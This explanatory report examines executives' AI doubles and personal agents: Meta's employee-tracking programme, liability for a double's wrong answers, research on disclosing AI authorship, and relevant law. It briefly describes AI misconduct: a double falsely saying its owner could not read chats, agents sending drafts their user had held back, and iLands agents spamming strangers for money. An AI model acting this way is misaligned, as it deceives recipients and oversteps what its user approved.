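In April, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote to staff that agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed it. In May, Meta called off planning for a second wave of layoffs, although at least 11 units had adopted pods by June. In July, Zuckerberg told employees that agent technology had not "accelerated" as fast as he had expected.

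Nelson told TechTarget that his company would not give an agent executive-level authority. That is a sensible rule, but an agent that only reports can still influence decisions. If an executive asks which projects are behind schedule and the agent lists only three of the five, the executive will not question the other two, even though nobody decided to skip them.

### Why staff can't easily refuse

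An employee who objects to her boss's agent can't disconnect it, and she can't stop writing the messages it reads, because writing them is part of her job. Those messages can also become training data. Allaire trained his double on internal communications that presumably include exchanges with employees, whose questions would then have helped shape the answers their colleagues get.

Asking a double a question also gives information away. Suppose Ana is going to have a back operation and hasn't told anyone yet. She asks her boss's double how he would react to someone taking six weeks off. If the system stores the question and her boss can read the log, he may learn of the operation weeks before Ana meant to tell him. Removing her name might not help, because in a team of twelve, a summary noting that one person had asked about long medical leave would point to Ana as soon as she was away.

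It is not publicly known whether Circle and Uber keep these conversations or who can read them. Companies have an ordinary reason to store them, since they need to find out when a double gives wrong answers. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky knows that his double, which talks to the public, has about 100 conversations a day, so the service that runs it at least counts them.

A log of rehearsals would be especially awkward because staff take their presentations to Dara AI before the presentations are ready. A boss with access could see who needed many attempts or who dropped a good idea after the first. An employee who suspected the boss could see the log might practise with a colleague instead. But if Dara AI predicts Khosrowshahi's questions well, she would be less prepared for the real meeting than people who had used it.

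An employer could promise to delete the logs within weeks, never show them to executives and never use them in performance reviews. Staff would have to take that on trust, and in 2026 Meta's employees saw how badly such a promise can go wrong.

### Meta's recording of its employees

In April 2026 Meta began to install software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on the computers of its American staff. Its purpose was to train AI models on how people use computers, whereas the CEO agent's was to answer Zuckerberg's questions. There is no evidence that MCI data reached his agent.

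Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), based on internal memos, reported that MCI recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted real examples because its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content.

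Employees couldn't opt out of Meta's tracking programme at first, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Executives apparently could, since the staff's *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* objects to a "selective opt-out" for them. Zuckerberg defended the programme at a company meeting. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes a leaked recording in which he told staff that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for the job.

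MCI collected more than the first announcement suggested. On May 29, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and chat messages that colleagues in other countries sent to Americans, despite the promise to record only staff in the United States. Meta told employees that it would separate the data from their identities and therefore couldn't look up or delete one person's records. This protects employees from curious colleagues but also prevents them from having their own data removed.

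One employee used Claude to analyse MCI's log files. She concluded that MCI also collected web addresses and copied text and stored them unencrypted, and that it could be used to build a full model of how an office worker does the job. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't address the details.

More than 1,600 employees had signed the petition by the end of May. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that in June Meta let staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to opt out entirely. On June 22, an engineer issued an internal security notice. Anyone at Meta could open data from the programme, which was spread over 45,000 tables and included private conversations and information about people's performance.

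Meta paused MCI the same day. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying it had "no indication at this time" that employees had accessed the data improperly. Bosworth admitted that the programme had fallen short of its own privacy review. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that MCI was still suspended but not cancelled in mid-September, and that Meta indicated participation would be optional if the programme resumed. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

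The petition led to half-hour breaks, but the recording stopped only after a security failure. Stone's promise covered only Meta's own use of the data. While the tables were open, a manager could have looked up private conversations or performance information even if no one at the company had decided to use them in a review.

American law gives staff little protection from monitoring. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on monitoring workers and that state laws require at most a general notice. Staff in California may have slightly more protection than this suggests, because they have rights to see, correct and delete personal data, as noted in the petition. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, said the programme would probably have been illegal in Europe. German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in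 exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime. Kleanthi Sardeli, of the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that even Meta's indirect collection of messages from European staff could break EU law, because people had written them to do their work, not to train a model. The same objection could apply to an executive's double that learns from staff messages.

### Whether these agents remove useful disagreement

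Ottino and Uzzi are glad that AI can save organisations a lot of wasted effort on scheduling, approvals and reconciling data, which they call "coordination friction". But they want to keep "cognitive friction", the resistance an idea meets from people who see a problem differently. When an answer passes up through several people, one may challenge the question, and another may remember that the company tried the same thing three years ago. An agent skips those people and returns one coherent answer, which is easy to mistake for an intelligent one.

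Ottino and Uzzi also worry that the agent learns from its user's earlier questions and assumptions. An executive could then get his own views back in a more persuasive form and mistake them for an outside opinion. They compare this to a mirror, and would prefer a "sparring partner" that looks for evidence that doesn't fit its user's views and builds the strongest case against them.

But layers of staff can remove disagreement as well as add it, since few managers enjoy passing bad news upwards. Even fairly honest managers can lose most of the bad news between them. In a hypothetical chain of four managers who each pass on 80% of the warnings they hear, only 41% of the original warnings would reach the chief executive. An agent that reads an engineer's original message could deliver the warning intact. Ottino and Uzzi agree that the information reaching a chief executive is already filtered,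 but they think an agent may make matters worse by reducing contact with the people who would object.

An agent can find an objection that someone wrote in a project document, but not a doubt that a director would have mentioned only if asked. Staff may also write less frankly in a channel once they know that the boss's agent reads it, and save their real opinions for phone calls. The agent would then also be reading reports that had been filtered, in this case by the people who wrote them.

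Ottino and Uzzi use the example of Meta, which dropped its most aggressive staff cuts after internal data cast doubt on the benefits of AI coding. According to Politis, code changes to internal platforms had risen by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users had risen by only 36%. An agent built to retrieve information could easily have found those two numbers. Employees also filled Meta's internal network with complaints, and some confronted Bosworth directly. Reuters couldn't establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of his agent. The argument is plausible as an account of how organisations work, but nobody has tested it on these agents.

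Klarna's phone line is a better example of the danger. Sandström set it up after budget cuts and had the double designed to be agreeable and apologetic. He later said he "didn't want to hear the whining in the meetings anymore". Some of those complaints may have been useful, and a complaint made to a machine that always apologises may never reach anyone who could act on it.

Staff who rehearse with Dara AI, Khosrowshahi's double, might cut whatever it criticizes, so that he sees only proposals that already suit him. Or they might use it to find his likely objections and prepare better answers, which would improve the argument in the meeting. He could get some idea of which is happening by asking teams what they cut after rehearsing.

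An executive could also tell an information-gathering agent to include the best evidence against its summary and to name the people who disagree, so that he can call them. This would restore some of the lost contact. But it would also give him a list of his critics, and staff might reasonably want to decide for themselves when to tell him they disagree.

### Who answers when a double gets it wrong

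Suppose Ana asks her boss's AI double whether she can carry ten days of holiday into next year. It says yes, so she works through December, then learns in January that the limit is five.

Her claim to the other five days rests on apparent authority. It is fairly good because the company itself presented the double to staff as a way to consult her boss. It would be weaker if the company had warned everyone that the double can't approve anything, if no sensible person would believe the promise (twice her salary, for example), or if the promise came from a rehearsal tool like Dara AI. Nelson thinks companies are responsible for their agents just as they are for their employees. The Air Canada decision supports him on promises to customers, but there is no comparable ruling yet on an executive's double.

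So the company, rather than the boss personally or the provider, would probably have to put things right. Inside the company, the boss should still have to explain why he let a double answer questions about holidays. If he never reads its conversations, he may not find out about the mistake until several people have relied on it.

Kenny Pyle, an analyst at SHRM, asks whom an employee should follow if the chief executive's double and her own manager give different advice. The choice can be harder when neither has clearly made a mistake. The manager is safer to follow because he knows the circumstances and has real authority over her work, but the double speaks in the voice of someone who outranks him. A company can avoid the problem by telling staff, before they start using the double, that nothing it says overrides a manager's instructions.

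A script makes it much simpler for investors to tell who is responsible for a statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that, under the main federal rule against securities fraud, the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. By that test, Sidhu or his bank made the statements on the call, regardless of what voice delivered them. The test would be harder to apply to a double that answered analysts' questions live, because no human would have approved its particular answers. A court might still hold the bank responsible for choosing to let the double speak, and a bank would be unwise to count on avoiding liability.

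The log of Ana's conversation with the double is her best evidence about her holiday, but it could also have revealed her operation. Deleting every log would protect her privacy but leave her unable to prove what the double told her. The company could instead send her a copy of each answer and prevent her boss from reading the stored conversations.

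## Disclosure and trust: how recipients respond

When Ana asks her boss's AI double about her holiday, she knows she is asking a machine. But when Ana's own agent proposes moving dinner to Saturday, Tom gets no warning that software wrote the message, which comes from her address and sounds like her. If he finds out later, he may wonder whether Ana saw it and whether she really means to come on Saturday.

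### Three things a recipient may want to know

Tom might ask whether an AI wrote the message, whether any human read it before it went out, and whether Ana stands behind it, meaning that she will treat it as her own word. The answers can differ, because Ana can stand behind a message she never read if she has decided to honour any dinner plans her agent makes. She can also read a draft and decide to think it over, but the agent might send it anyway.

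*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes a similar problem in its taxonomy of agent failures. As agents become more independent, people may be unsure in what capacity an agent is acting and what authority its actions carry, even if they know it is an AI.

A label such as "AI-assisted" indicates only who wrote a message, and only loosely. It applies both to a message in which a model corrected one comma and to a message that no human has seen.

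| Note on the message | Did an AI write it? | Did a human read it first? | Does Ana stand behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-assisted" | At least partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| "Sent automatically by Ana's AI agent" | Yes | Probably not | Unknown |
| "Ana's agent sent this. She hasn't read it but will keep any date you agree." | Yes | No | Yes, on the date |
| "I used AI for the wording and checked it. Ana" | Partly | Yes | Yes |

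Which answer matters most to Tom depends on the message. If it proposes a dinner, he mainly needs to know that Ana will turn up, but if it says how sorry she is about his mother, he will care more about whether she wrote it.

### The Wade test

People are not very good at recognising AI-written messages, even from someone they work for. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) examined this at Zapier, an American software company with more than 700 employees. The researchers trained a chatbot on the Slack messages, emails and public statements of the chief executive, Wade Foster (*Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages*, Harvard Business Review, 2025). They collected questions from 105 employees, had both Foster and the bot answer them, and asked employees to tell the answers apart.

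Employees correctly identified the bot's answers 59% of the time, somewhat better than guessing. Those who had been at Zapier for three years or more were right 62% of the time, compared with 58% for newer staff, so knowing Foster longer helped only a little. Employees also rated answers they believed to be AI-generated as less helpful, even when Foster had written them.

Cause and effect could be reversed in that last result, since an employee might decide that an answer came from the bot because it seemed unhelpful. A second study helps to rule this out. The researchers showed 218 people in the United States answers in the style of company earnings calls, some from real chief executives and some from an AI that imitated them. Answers labelled as AI got lower ratings whoever had written them. Participants saw the label before they judged the answer, so the label probably caused the lower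 rating.

The test predates current models, which imitate people better, so employees today might do no better than chance. The effect of suspicion doesn't depend on how well the model writes, though it may change as people get used to AI. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when 69 people with machine learning expertise read research summaries. The readers were confident but couldn't reliably tell which summaries a model had written, and their guesses affected their ratings. Summaries that a model had edited from a human original did best. That study also used an older, small model.

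Foster told Harvard Business Review that every answer he read from the bot sounded like him, but that he sometimes thought "I kind of disagree". Even an employee who correctly guessed that the bot had written such an answer wouldn't have known that Foster disagreed with it.

### What a label does to the sender

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested how an AI label changes what people think of a message's sender (*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, 2025). In their main experiment, 280 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who sent a message thanking them, apologising, bragging or blaming them. About half saw a label stating that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". GPT-4 had written all the messages, so only the label differed. Participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

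| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly made people think less of John when he was being nice. Their opinion of him rose slightly when he was bragging or blaming, but this could be chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label makes a message weaker evidence of character, good or bad, rather than simply counting against the sender.

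In an earlier, more direct test of this idea, 119 other people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. Dividing the warm rating by the sum of the two gives a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the message reveals nothing about John's warmth. The label lowered the apology's score from 0.75 to 0.50 and raised the blame message's score from 0.39 to 0.50, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. There is therefore good evidence that AI undermines an apology, but only weak evidence that it softens an accusation.

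The label also lowered John's competence rating, from 4.70 to 4.09. When asked why he had used AI, people mostly supposed he needed help finding the words, and few thought he didn't care. If Tom reacts the same way, a labelled request to move dinner would make Ana seem only a little less warm, but he would value a labelled apology for moving it a third time much less than one she wrote herself.

The amount of AI help also matters. Carrier Management (2025) reported on a study of supervisors' messages in which 83% of employees considered the supervisor sincere when AI had helped a little, compared with 40% to 52% when it had helped a lot.

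The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from 13 experiments reported in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). The more than 5,000 participants, who included students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors, trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the declines in trust, which were 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for firms whose advertisements disclosed AI, and 20% for graphic designers.

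Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use lowers trust because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate. Frequent users of AI reacted much like everyone else. Trust also fell when people softened the disclosure by explaining that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

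### When a manager has to rely on an employee

Trust ratings don't show what people would do with something at stake. Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and two colleagues tested this behavior in a 2026 study in *The Leadership Quarterly*. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design.

In one study, paid workers wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes they had spent on it. A commercial detector then classified each post as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised. Acting as supervisors, 392 full-time managers saw the detector's result but not the post, and chose whether to rely on the worker's reported time or pay to verify it.

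A manager who relied on an honest report got $1.50, and one who relied on an exaggerated report got nothing. Verifying cut the manager's bonus to $1.00. The predicted probability that a manager relied on the report was 68% when the worker had written the post, 24% when AI had written it, and 11% when the worker had copied it from someone else.

Relying on a report pays $1.50 × *p* on average, where *p* is the chance that the report is honest, so it beats a certain $1.00 only when *p* is above two-thirds. A manager who cared only about the money would rely at 70% and verify at 60%. The 24% figure therefore doesn't mean that managers thought only 24% of AI users were honest. A modest loss of trust could change behaviour a lot, which may partly explain why the drop looks so much bigger than those in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

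The managers' suspicion was also partly reasonable. Someone who generates a post in a minute has more reason to exaggerate the time than someone who spent half an hour writing it. The managers also learned about the AI from a detector, not from the worker, so the experiment is closer to exposure, the worst case in Schilke and Reimann's results, than to honest disclosure.

The full study consisted of five games with real money and a field study of academics who supervise graduate students, according to the Hebrew-language report *מחקר* (בליזובסקי, 2026). The penalty remained when the organisation permitted AI, and even supervisors who used AI themselves imposed it. Only a policy that explicitly encouraged AI weakened the penalty enough that it was no longer statistically significant, though some penalty may have remained.

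### When the sender is an agent

All of these experiments test AI-written text or other work that a person takes credit for, and none involves an agent that decides by itself to write to somebody. The survey by Guo and colleagues comes closer, since recipients were less comfortable with identifying details when they imagined an agent sending these.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) recounts an experiment, published by Luo and colleagues in 2019, in which an AI made real sales calls. Disclosing that the caller was an AI cut purchases by more than 79%. Such systems were far less capable then, and customers had better reason to hang up. The caller was also a company's sales bot rather than a friend's agent.

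More recent evidence comes from people who received unsolicited emails from agents in the summer and autumn of 2026. Many of these agents came from iLands, a platform that lets agents have their own email addresses and contact people. On September 8, an agent called Christopher wrote to Jonas Kgomo about a publishing tool called Caveat. Kgomo describes the email in *When the Senders Are Machines*. Christopher criticised the tool's marketing, offered to write a memo, disclosed that it was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer". Kgomo still couldn't tell whether a person or the software had decided to contact him, or who would take responsibility if he replied.

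The security expert Bruce Schneier received an even franker email, which he describes in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). The sender introduced itself as "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one". It had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity or to claim to be human if sincerely asked. The identity rule prevents impersonation but also gives the agent a reason not to name the person responsible for it. Schneier found the two such emails he received "vaguely coherent" and observed that plenty of humans write to him in the same way.

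Other recipients were less patient. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports about half a dozen emails from iLands agents in two days, offering to do the writer's research. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes the agents as doing useless tasks and then begging for money. Disclosing that they were AIs evidently didn't earn these agents much goodwill. But people would probably also resent a human stranger who asked them for money, so the complaints don't show how Tom would react to an agent working for a friend.

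The complaints show how AI-written email shifts work to recipients. Kafasis (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox*, argues that a long, well-written email used to be worth a look because it took effort to write, but AI can now produce one in seconds. Heer (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too*, adds that such emails have no unsubscribe link, so the recipient has to refuse each sender individually. If an agent writes to 1,000 people and each spends 15 seconds deciding to ignore it, they lose more than four hours in total. Heer wishes that email had been invented with a small postage fee, which would have put some of the burden on the sender.

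Some recipients refuse to deal with AI agents or AI-written messages. JPMorgan Chase won't let unvetted agents access customers' accounts. In *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, Tangermann (2026) reports that the head of a recruiting company banned AI-written messages among her staff after she received too many on Slack. Another chief executive threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text.

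A refusal can hurt the person behind the agent. In *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), people in a group discussion could have an AI proxy voice their opinions. One participant noticed that the others gradually stopped treating the proxy as a person, and felt uncomfortable because they were dismissing the participant's own opinion. This is a single account, but Ana might feel the same if Tom ignored every message from her agent.

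It is unclear whether people would trust an agent more or less than a person who admits to using AI. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat and Manoli (2025) found that describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening. A note saying that no human had read a message might have the same effect. But Schilke and Reimann, quoted in Glessmer (2025), found that people trust someone who discloses using AI "even less than an autonomous AI agent performing the same task". They suggest this is because the person's role becomes ambiguous, whereas an agent's is clear. If that holds for private messages, recipients might trust Ana's agent more if it wrote under its own name than if it wrote as Ana with an AI label.

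A recipient can also reply with an agent of their own, but there is little evidence of how this works outside experiments such as Project Deal, where everyone had agreed to it. This would help with unwanted sales pitches, because Tom's agent could decline hundreds of them without bothering him. Between friends it creates a new problem, because Tom's agent and Ana's agent could disclose everything properly to each other and agree on Saturday without either friend reading the messages.

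### Ways out of the disclosure dilemma

If Ana tells Tom about her agent, she loses some of his trust, but hiding it would deceive him. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a study in which 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention using it.

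Hiding an agent's involvement misleads the recipient even if they never find out, and it becomes riskier as the agent sends more messages. Suppose, using invented figures, that telling Tom would lower his trust in Ana by 10 points, that finding out for himself would lower it by 15, and that each undisclosed message has a 1% chance of being detected. If the agent writes to Tom twice a week, the chance that he has found out after a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴, or 65%, so the expected loss from hiding is 9.7 points, about the same as from telling him. After two years it is 13.1. Someone who uses AI for one cover letter may go undetected, but a person whose agent writes to the same friends for years will probably be found out.

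For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), Farooq, Khan and Raza interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Pakistan about AI. They argue that people read disclosure as a statement about whether anyone checked the work. The student accepted AI wording that expressed the teacher's own judgement, but not feedback the teacher had pasted in without reading. A label that says only that AI was used doesn't show what checking was done, so they suggest saying what the person checked and changed.

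This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that mentioning human review didn't prevent the loss of trust. Both findings could be right if a specific account of the review works better than a general assurance. *How to Disclose?* (2026) gives some support for this from crowdfunding, where more explicit disclosure made creators seem more competent and made people more willing to pledge money. But backers expect details on a project page, while Tom might find it odd if a dinner invitation came with a paragraph about how Ana approved it.

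A disclosure note also has to be true. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* describes a reporter asking the AI double of Dara Ladjevardian, whose company makes such doubles, whether Ladjevardian could see their chat. The double said no, but Ladjevardian himself said he could and blamed a bug. The harness, the software that runs the model, should write the note because its log is more reliable than the model's own account. Even then, "Ana approved this" is weak evidence that Ana read what she approved, because people readily click through approval prompts.

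**Telling people once.** Foster doesn't label individual messages, but everyone at Zapier knows that he uses AI, and he told Harvard Business Review that he "must stand by everything in the message". This answers the question that usually matters most to his staff. Ana could do the same by telling Tom that her agent handles her diary and that she will keep any date it agrees to. This works for people who know her, but a stranger would still need a note in the agent's message.

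**Making AI use normal.** Schilke and Reimann suggest that the penalty for disclosing AI use could shrink where people see AI as legitimate, and the results on explicit encouragement support this. A company can adopt a policy that encourages AI use, though USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research in which employees' mistrust of their organisation discouraged them from disclosing. Friends would have to wait for customs to change. Schilke and Reimann also consider mandatory disclosure enforced with AI detectors. This would stop honest people from being the only ones penalised, but it would be unfair to anyone whose own writing a detector mistook for AI output.

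**Disclosing the purpose.** In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 98% of those who saw no AI label still knew they had talked to a chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them was what made it less persuasive. Someone bargaining with Ana's agent would similarly benefit from knowing that it works for her and is seeking a low price. The AI label would still be useful in email, which gives fewer clues than a chat window that the sender is an AI.

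The simplest remedy is not to have the agent write messages whose value depends on who wrote them. Choudhury recommends that executives use AI for impersonal writing and avoid it for personal messages to people who know them well. Ana's agent could propose Saturday and let her write the apology.

### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty probably covers Tom when Ana's agent writes to him by itself, because it isn't limited to the provider's own customers. It is less clear whether the duty applies when Ana reads the agent's draft and sends it herself, because she could argue that Tom is dealing with her rather than with an AI.

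The same article requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to give providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to comply. If the marks survive copying and editing, Tom's mail program could eventually label such messages automatically.

Another rule in Article 50 covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that the text is AI-generated unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption doesn't extend to private messages. The rule also doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so any duty to inform Tom would fall on the provider rather than on Ana.

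The United States has no general federal law of this kind, and the state laws are narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated. That might exclude Matt Robb's Facebook account, which Muse used to sell his keyboard but which he otherwise used himself. The law applies only to public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover email.

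Since 2024, businesses in Utah that use generative AI to deal with consumers must disclose it if a consumer clearly asks. Maine has gone further since September 2025, requiring businesses to tell consumers about a chatbot if a reasonable person could take it for a human. Both laws protect consumers from businesses. Neither was written for cases where a consumer's agent haggles with an employee of, say, an internet company, and the employee may mistake the agent for a human.

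A message to Tom could comply with all of these laws by stating that an AI sent it, but he would still have to ask Ana whether she was coming on Saturday.
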